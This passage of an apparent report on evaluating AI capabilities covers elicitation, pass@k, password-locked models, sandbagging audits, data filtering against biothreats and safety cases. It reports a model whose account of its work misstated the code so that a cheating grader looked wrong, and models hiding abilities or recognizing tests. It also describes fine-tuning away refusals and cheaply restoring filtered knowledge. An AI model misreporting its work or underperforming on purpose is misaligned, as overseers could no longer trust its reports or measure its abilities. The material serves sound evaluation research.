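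The time limits probably made the judges easier to mislead, and the models were small by current standards. But an accidental case from November 2026 suggests that the problem persists in much stronger models. When peralice skimmed attempts by Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work made the grader seem to be at fault. On closer inspection, the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. One case can't show whether training on approval was the cause, but a judge who had relied on the account would have approved the work.

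## Why a model may not show an ability, and how it is drawn out

A model that can infer how skilled a writer is will tend to continue the text at that level of skill. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and omit a necessary safety check 2 percent of the time, while the other half are careless and omit it 40 percent of the time. If a file already has two functions without the check, its author is 400 times as likely to be careless as careful, and a good predictor gives the next function about a 40 percent chance of lacking the check. After two functions that include the check, that chance is about 12 percent, though the predictor may be equally able to write the check in both cases.

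To find out what a model can do, researchers may therefore have to change the prompt or the model itself. They call this elicitation. It includes better prompts, repeated sampling, tools and further training, as long as they bring out something the model can already do or nearly do.

### Bad code after bad code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) measured how bugs in a prompt affect the code written by Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. Codex wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, than when the examples were clean, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. The results with clean examples showed that the model could write better code than it did after buggy ones.

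*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models wrote more correct code than smaller ones even after buggy prompts. The gap grew because they improved by more when the prompt was clean. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had simply confused Codex by being unlike its training data, since GitHub contains plenty of code with the same kinds of bug.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) had seven later models complete real Java programs at places where a programmer had once made a mistake. GPT-4 completed 12 percent of these lines correctly, compared with 30 percent of ordinary lines. On average, 44 percent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical one. This is weaker evidence that models match the quality of the context, because the places where programmers make mistakes are probably harder, and the models may have memorized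 the old buggy version.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of current systems in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They gave 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects to five coding agents, which can read and edit a project's files and run programs. Each task was to fill in a missing piece of code where a memory error was possible. They prepared two versions of every project, identical except that similar code elsewhere was secure in one and insecure in the other. They counted a solution as secure if the project still built and an input known to trigger the error did not crash it.

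GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91 percent of the time in the secure projects and 42 percent in the insecure ones. The average drop for the five agents was 35 percentage points. Yet when the researchers asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents found the flaw in 70 percent of cases. When the researchers asked why they had written the code that way, the agents mostly answered that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Warning the agents not to copy bugs and giving them a general reminder about security each narrowed the gap, but neither closed it.

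These agents have had a lot of post-training, so next-token prediction may not be the whole explanation. Human programmers also follow the conventions of a project they join, and an agent might take a missing check as a sign that another part of the program already performs it. In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues asked for new web applications unrelated to the existing ones beside them. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by only 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. So the quality of surrounding code has a much smaller effect when the task gives an agent no reason to consult it.

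A model's own mistakes can make its later answers worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The more of the earlier answers the researchers replaced with wrong ones, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters.

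Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to continue whatever pattern it sees. These models may also start fresh on each turn because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the conversation. However, reasoning doesn't seem to prevent the problem completely. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that leaving failed attempts in the prompt lowered the performance of 11 models by 10 to 20 percent on reasoning tasks. The models tended to repeat the structure of the earlier errors, sometimes even after correctly judging the attempts to be wrong.

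### Thinking to predict people, or copying how people think

Which prompt works best may depend on how the model produces its answers. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. In the first case, a model might work out how a court case will end because that helps it predict the newspaper report. In the second, it might have learned to write the steps a lawyer would go through, and reach the right conclusion because those steps are sound.

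Christiano proposed a test in which a model is prompted to predict the outcome of a news story directly, then to predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the outcome. If the second prompt gets better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected each prompt to be better in some respects. Models have a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, and a direct prediction can use it. But he thought copying human steps was the most useful approach for most economically valuable work.

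Copying human steps would give a model close to the lowest possible loss little more than a tiny amount of extra computation. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models reach that point, so his question is an empirical one about the models people actually build.

Testers need to know the answer because a prompt that reveals one kind of ability can miss the other. In the neuroscience test described earlier, researchers inferred the models' predictions by comparing the perplexity of two abstracts, without asking for reasoning. A tester who asked only for written reasoning might have underestimated what those models could predict.

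Written reasoning, or chain of thought, also complicates Christiano's test, because it gives a model more consecutive steps of computation whether or not those steps resemble a person's. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and asked for the new total. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, handled only a few words. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason first, handled more than 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176. Adding up a list takes no special human insight, so much of this gain probably comes from storing intermediate results. A fair version of Christiano's test would have to separate that benefit from the benefit of thinking as a person does. It would also work best on base models, because reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning unlike anything a person would write.

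### Prompts, repeated tries and tools

Prompting is the easiest way to draw out an ability. A tester can show the model solved examples, say that an expert is writing, or ask for reasoning. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, a tester could reasonably tell it to imitate a professional translator, but not give it a French dictionary. By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every prompt.

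Repeated sampling can reveal abilities that a model shows only occasionally. Researchers measure it with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

If a model succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 8 percent. The model therefore has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

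| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and an average success rate can be misleading. A model that always solves one particular problem in a hundred and never solves the others also has an average of 1 percent, but more attempts wouldn't help it. For three of the programming problems that Chen and colleagues used, Codex's probability of success on a single attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, Codex is almost certain to solve each of the first two at least once and has about a 39 percent chance of solving the third. Over all 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8 percent with one attempt and 70.2 percent with 100.

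Nobody knows p exactly, so Chen and colleagues estimated pass@k by generating 200 programs for each problem and counting the correct ones. Suppose two of the 200 are correct. The probability that a random selection of 100 misses both is 100/200 × 99/199, or about 25 percent, so the estimate of pass@100 is 75 percent. Putting the observed rate of 1 percent into the formula above would give 63 percent. Chen and colleagues avoided that shortcut because it underestimates pass@k on average.

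A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can recognize a success. Chen and colleagues show how much this matters with Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct functions. It solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt at each. When they generated 100 programs per problem and chose the one the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 percent. When they used the unit tests to choose, it solved 77.5 percent. Someone trying to break into a computer can see immediately whether an attempt has worked, but following instructions for a long laboratory procedure may require carrying out each version to find out.

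Researchers can also have trouble recognizing real successes. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 99 percent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Even when the answer is a number, some attempts may reach the correct one through faulty reasoning. A high pass@k is more convincing when the attempts are programs or proofs that a computer can check.

Tools can help a model produce answers and check them. For example, a model that can run its own programs can discard those that fail, much as unit tests filtered out failing programs for Codex-S. Tools also let a model do things it cannot do alone, so a better score with tools isn't necessarily evidence of a hidden ability. For someone worried about misuse, it hardly matters whether the ability comes from the model or the tools, because a user would have both. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that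 their experiments, which test whether training can bring out hidden abilities, don't measure how much tools would add.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

When an elicitation method fails, the tester usually can't tell whether the ability is absent or the method was too weak. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows how much ability can be recovered. They then tried to recover that ability without the password.

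Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. For tasks with long answers, such as programming or mathematics problems, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because an answer such as "B" carries little information about how to behave and is easy to memorize. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, often even when each area had a different password. But training on a subject that was never locked did little to unlock the locked subjects.

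The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below what they could do with the password. Testers would face the same problem with a model that is better at a task than anyone who could demonstrate it.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to score answers, but the model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reinforce. In one of the methods that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the locked model wrote 640 solutions in each round, and they trained it on the best 64:

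- If it solves 10 percent of problems, about 64 solutions are correct, and nearly all the training examples are good.
- If it solves 1 percent, about six are correct, and the other 58 training examples are random failures.
- If it solves 0.1 percent, more than half of the rounds contain no correct solution at all.

The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and criticizing code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never found a correct answer.

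Locks that researchers add by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their models had been trained specifically on the strong behavior, which may have made it easier to draw out than a naturally hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), training on a single correct demonstration also restored full performance where prompting was unreliable, but the same training sometimes improved models that weren't hiding anything.

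Later researchers have unlocked models by editing their internal activity. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's activity with and without the password and found the direction in which the two differed. They then set the activity's position along that direction to the value it had with the password. On 11 locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94 to 101 percent of the difference between locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. Adding random noise to the model's parameters, which earlier researchers had proposed, failed on all 11.

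In one model, the edited value was −28 when the ability was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value was about 60 percent of the way from −28 to 68, then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero, less than a third of the way, recovered only 26 percent of the difference in accuracy. An evaluator whose edit was slightly too weak could therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

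Le and colleagues needed examples of the model answering honestly to find the right value, and they got them from these locked models by using the password. An evaluator without the password would need another source of examples. The direction also depends on how the model came to hide its abilities. A direction found with grade-school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge behind the same kind of lock, but directions from models prompted to hide abilities did not work on models fine-tuned to hide them.

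The method failed on models that had gone through circuit-breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal activity while it answers. An edit at one point didn't help because later layers scrambled the activity again. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares several methods on both kinds of model:

| Method (accuracy in percent) | Password-locked, Mistral base | Password-locked, Mistral instruct | Circuit-broken, Mistral base | Circuit-broken, Mistral instruct |
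|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the parameters | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Editing the network of attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

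Here, two simple prompts beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their multiple-choice lock to resist a prompt with a correct example in it, which may partly explain the difference. Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 to 17 points across five runs on the locked base model, so a tester who ran it once could easily have got an unusually low score. No method was best on all four models, which is a good reason to try several and keep the highest score.

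### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reveal it?

Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to improve a model's reasoning. If this training only draws out abilities the base model already has, a tester could in principle find them by sampling the base model enough times. But if the training adds abilities, the tester could miss them in the base model however many samples they take.

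*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly reveals abilities the base model already has. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their reinforcement-trained versions in pass@k when k is large. Base models already backtrack and check their work some of the time, and reinforcement learning tends to make a model's solutions less varied. Other researchers try to get equally good reasoning out of base models without further training.

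*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. A single random attempt succeeded 23.5 percent of the time, so these problems were well within the model's reach, and the result is weak evidence about harder ones. In another experiment, the early gains from training came mainly from putting answers in the required format. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent on a measure that ignored formatting errors. The researchers conclude that short training mostly brings out existing ability and that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

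Defenders of reinforcement learning argue that it can find new solutions if the problems are unfamiliar enough and training lasts long enough. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), which surveys both sides, suggests that the effect depends on how hard the problems are for the base model. Reinforcement learning makes success more reliable on problems the base model can already solve, and it may produce new behavior on problems near the limit of the model's ability. The survey also describes evidence that training on a stronger model's answers does raise pass@k, presumably because those answers contain something new.

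A model learns nothing from plain reinforcement learning on problems it always fails. The usual method compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes using a teacher to give a little help on selected problems that are just out of reach. Once a few attempts succeed, reinforcement learning can build on them. This improved pass@256 more consistently than plain reinforcement learning did, although part of the gain came from the teacher's help.

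The dispute is partly about what should count as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that training expands a model's capabilities only if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. If training only raises the success rate on problems the base model could already solve, the paper counts that as an improvement in efficiency. But a language model normally gives every possible token at least a minute probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution by chance. Taken literally, the definition means that reinforcement learning can expand almost nothing that a model does purely by writing text.

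When the number of attempts is realistically limited, reinforcement learning can appear to add a new ability. Suppose a proof depends on 20 decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It finds the whole proof about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate for each decision to 90 percent, the model finds the proof 12 percent of the time. The base model already made each of the correct choices often, but testing both models would suggest that only the trained one could prove the theorem.

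## What dangerous-capability evaluations can infer

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator usually knows something about how the developers trained the model and has the results of a limited number of attempts. Four conclusions are tempting:

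- The developers built the model for a narrow purpose, so it lacks the ability.
- The training objective rewards the ability, so the model has it.
- We tried to get the model to do it and failed, so it can't.
- The developers removed the relevant data, so the model never learned it.

### Purpose, objective and ability

A model's purpose is a poor guide to its abilities if its training objective was broader. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model built to help biologists, which was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, to predict each next letter. If the training data had included viruses that infect people, the same objective would have rewarded the model for learning how those viruses work.

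The developers saw this risk and left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants. Their reason, quoted in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), was to ensure that the model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

The argument from narrowness is stronger when the training data were narrow. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of genome models, includes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on prokaryotes, such as bacteria. It failed badly on tasks about eukaryotes, which depend on molecular machinery that prokaryotes lack. It was the only model of its kind in the comparison, and further training on eukaryotes might have closed part of the gap.

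A model may also lack abilities that its objective rewards. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes with the same design as ESM-2, the protein model described earlier. Some models trained on viral proteins and others did not. Predicting hidden amino acids rewarded every model in the first group for learning about viral proteins. But in tests of how well the models ranked the effects of mutations in these proteins, training on viral proteins made a significant difference only at 650 million parameters and above. At 8, 35 and 150 million parameters, the models gained little or nothing measurable from it.

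Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, which contains plenty of medical writing. They had to switch to a collection of educational pages before the models learned enough medicine to make the experiment worth running. Knowing the training objective helps an evaluator decide which capabilities to test for, but the evaluator still has to test whether the model has them.

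### What a hundred failures rule out

Suppose an evaluator has a model attempt a task 100 times, and it fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 100 independent failures is (1 − p)^100. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

*(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03*

A model that succeeds more than about 3 percent of the time would therefore have succeeded at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. (Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same rate.) The probability that the true rate is below 3 percent isn't necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely the evaluator thought the ability was before testing.

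A 3 percent success rate can be high enough to matter, because someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.97^50) of succeeding at least once.

| Failures with no success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 50 attempts, at that bound | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
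| 100 | 3.0% | 78% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 14% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 26% |

The evaluator would need about 2,900 failures in a row to bring the estimated chance of a success in 50 attempts down to 5 percent. That is feasible for short questions but very expensive for a task that takes an agent a day.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the evaluator instead makes ten attempts at each of ten different tasks, the 100 failures may be much weaker evidence. In the extreme case, the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, so the 100 attempts amount to only ten observations, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks the model can do is 26 percent.

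More attempts don't help if they all share the same flaw. A password-locked model could fail 10,000 times and then succeed as soon as someone typed the password. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Refusals are a more ordinary problem. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss, which OpenAI was preparing to release for anyone to download, on a set of biology questions. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. After it was trained to comply and to do better at biology, it scored higher than human experts on the same questions.

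Average scores can mislead evaluators too. Black and colleagues point out that someone misusing a model can tolerate far more failures than a legitimate user. A model that usually gives useless answers but occasionally gives a dangerous one may therefore be more worrying than a model with a better average. They call for "rule-out" evaluations, which are sensitive enough that a negative result is good evidence that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely.

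### Testing against a determined attacker

A developer that offers a model only through its own website can monitor users and block some requests. Once people can download the model's parameters, they can retrain it however they like, and the developer can't take it back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore argues that tests of a downloadable model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning.

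Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, tried to estimate the worst case by doing what a capable attacker might do. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods in two ways:

- They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities.
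- They trained it to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss model did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on most of the company's own biology tests, and on average did about as well as o3 on tests by the outside organization SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after this training.

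This is much stronger evidence than failed prompts would have been. But OpenAI had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a model as capable as o3 may not have been far below the threshold. The test also used methods from August 2025, and the parameters will remain available to attackers with better ones.

Wallace and colleagues had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, which brought no further improvement. This result doesn't rule out an ability that the model shows on one attempt in 50, because taking the most common answer would hide it. Someone able to check each attempt could still use that ability.

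Developers who don't plan to release a model's parameters also test versions without refusal training, which they call "helpful-only". In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company cautions that the test relies on simulation and appears saturated, meaning scores are now too high to distinguish between models. A high score on such a test doesn't establish that a model could run a real campaign, but developers can no longer use the test to argue that it couldn't.

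Because tests can miss some of a model's abilities, developers can leave a margin by acting before the model's score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 45. If better prompts and fine-tuning raised earlier models' scores by up to 20 points after release, a margin of 15 is too small.

Companies have also taken precautions when their tests were inconclusive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research. One way to cross its threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation, so the company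 doesn't have to wait for the acceleration to happen.

### Arguments from inability

Evaluators use these results in safety cases. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

The simplest safety case for an AI system is an argument from inability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes this as an argument that the system couldn't do certain harmful things even if nobody tried to stop it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a template for such an argument about cyberattacks.

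Failed tests are only part of the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't break into well-defended networks because it fails a set of hacking challenges. Reviewers would need reasons to believe that real break-ins require the skills tested in the challenges, and that nobody with access to the model could get much more out of it than the testers did. A real attacker might avoid the hardest challenge by stealing an employee's password, or might fine-tune the model for longer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that justifying the thresholds and the validity of the tests is most of the work.

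Arguments from inability also stop working as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* expected early safety cases to rely on them and later ones to argue instead that a dangerous ability will not cause unacceptable harm. Anthropic's policy now likewise says that a developer arguing that its models won't sabotage the company's work may at first rely heavily on the limits of the models' abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on what the models can access, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive people. The policy also notes that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, which would weaken the evidence of inability when it is most needed.

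Besides its claim of inability for gpt-oss, OpenAI argued that releasing the model would add little to what attackers could do, because on most of the biology tests some other downloadable model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those other models for biology, so the comparison probably underestimates them and overstates what gpt-oss adds. However, if every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, many small increases could make dangerous abilities widely available without any single release seeming significant.

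### Removing data as an experiment

Researchers can test which data a model needs to learn an ability by training one model on all the data and another on the same data with one subject removed. If the second model does as well as the first, the remaining data must have been enough. If it does much worse, the removed data mattered, at least for models of that size. Developers who want to keep an ability out of a model can use the same procedure.

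O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. A simple filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in some versions a small classifier then decided which of these to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training set.

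O'Brien and colleagues measured the knowledge missing from the filtered models with a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing should give 25 percent, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46 percent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options together, by comparing the perplexity of each answer. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

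The filtered models also resisted retraining better than models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it, through circuit-breaking or similar methods. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the other models could. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles undid circuit-breaking but did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

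However, a model that doesn't know a fact may still use it when given it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A filtered model with a search engine could therefore recover much of what its developers had removed. The researchers add that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model may not help much more in such cases.

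Removing whole documents from training data can discard a lot of harmless text and still miss short passages on the unwanted subject. Radford and colleagues had earlier filtered GPT-2's training data to keep only English documents, yet the model learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford therefore tried removing individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

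A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version of the experiment, the model could read these tokens but its loss did not include them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. The first version keeps sentences readable, but the model may still learn something about medical words by using them to predict other words.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model would need about 30 times less than a model filtered by removing documents, and more than 7,000 times less than one filtered by hiding tokens. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Because the filter directly affects the loss on medical words, the researchers also tested the models with exam questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on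 two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

A model that has never learned about medicine can apparently still recognize medical questions and be trained to refuse them. A simple probe could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well in the filtered models as in ordinary ones. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as the ordinary model, and it rarely refused anything else.

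Reducing the training data on a subject may have much less effect than removing it all. OpenAI roughly halved several sources of biological text in the training data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology. The comparison is loose because the models may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to treat a developer's statement that it "filtered" the data as evidence that a model lacks an ability.

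### Models that never saw certain viruses

Evo 2 is a real system from which developers removed data for safety. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when users prompted it for the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA. Its perplexity supports this. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses evenly has a perplexity of 4. On a set of human viruses, Black and colleagues measured a median of 3.83, which saves less than 0.07 bits per letter compared with guessing. (They had shortened the amount of DNA the model could read at once, which may have made it slightly worse.)

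They then fine-tuned Evo 2 on other human viruses. Its perplexity on viruses not in the fine-tuning data fell to 3.55, but this wasn't significantly better than after fine-tuning on viruses that infect only bacteria. They also tested a prediction task relevant to misuse, using a virus absent from all of the model's training. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, Evo 2 scored about the same as guessing before the fine-tuning and 0.59 after it. The fine-tuning recovered some ability, but someone who wanted to do this task would be better off with an existing specialized tool, which scored 0.8.

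Retraining restores an ability more easily when the new data closely resemble what is missing. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that after less than an hour of fine-tuning on close relatives of a virus, using a single GPU, Evo 2 could predict that virus's genome as well as ordinary DNA from the original training data. Generalizing to more distant relatives was much harder. In one case, much longer fine-tuning reduced perplexity by about a fifth, and in another it brought no significant improvement.

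Wei and colleagues also found that, without retraining Evo 2, a linear probe of its internal activity could predict the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as a protein model trained on viral proteins. This suggests that Evo 2 had learned something useful about these viruses from the rest of its data. But the probe had learned from several thousand laboratory measurements of viral mutations, and a probe of Llama, a text model, scored about two thirds as high, so much of the result may come from the probe's training. The predictions were also weak, and Wei and colleagues don't consider Evo 2's abilities readily exploitable.

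None of these tests could measure how much the exclusion had achieved, because they had no version of Evo 2 trained on the missing viruses. Maiwald and colleagues supplied this comparison for protein models. The table gives the improvement in predicting the effects of mutations as models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, measured as a change in rank correlation (a scale on which 1 means the model ranked every mutation correctly):

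| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| No viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

With no viral proteins in the training data, increasing the model's size still improved its predictions about viral mutations, by 36 percent as much as it would have with them. The margin of error is wide, from 13 to 60 percent, but the models evidently learned part of the ability from other proteins. Excluding viral proteins hurt predictions of a mutated protein's stability less than predictions of how well the mutated virus would function. This makes sense if much the same chemistry holds all proteins together, while a virus's success depends on things that only viruses do.

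The exclusion barely affected performance on other proteins. The loss on them changed by no more than 0.008 nats, and the two largest models became slightly better at predicting contacts in non-viral proteins.

However, Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all of the lost performance by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, cost at most $80 in computing. They estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

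It is unclear whether a missing ability is harder to restore in larger models. In the protein experiments, the amount of retraining grew with model size, even as a share of the original training, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed proportionally less for medical text. In both cases the cost was tiny compared with the million-dollar budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker. If a developer plans to release a model's parameters and argues that the model lacks an ability because its training data left out the relevant material, evaluators should therefore fine-tune the model on whatever relevant data an attacker could obtain and judge the fine-tuned version.

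## Prediction loss as a measure of capability

Dangerous-capability evaluations test one ability at a time and can miss abilities nobody thought to look for. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies also track a much simpler measure, the next-token loss of their base models. He considers progress on this measure the key to understanding advances in AI, and he wants developers to compare it and base shared safety standards on it. The proposal assumes that ability reliably increases as loss falls, an assumption that experiments on smaller models had only partly supported.

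### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published a chart of its base models' losses on code held out of their training data, so the models could not score well by having memorized it. The code comes from OpenAI's own codebase, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange that followed. The chart shows log-perplexity, which Raschka explains is the ordinary loss calculated with natural logarithms.

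The approximate figures for the two oldest models below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the probability a model would have to assign to each true token to get that loss.

| Model | Loss on held-out code (nats per token) | Equivalent probability of each true token |
|---|---|---|
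| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
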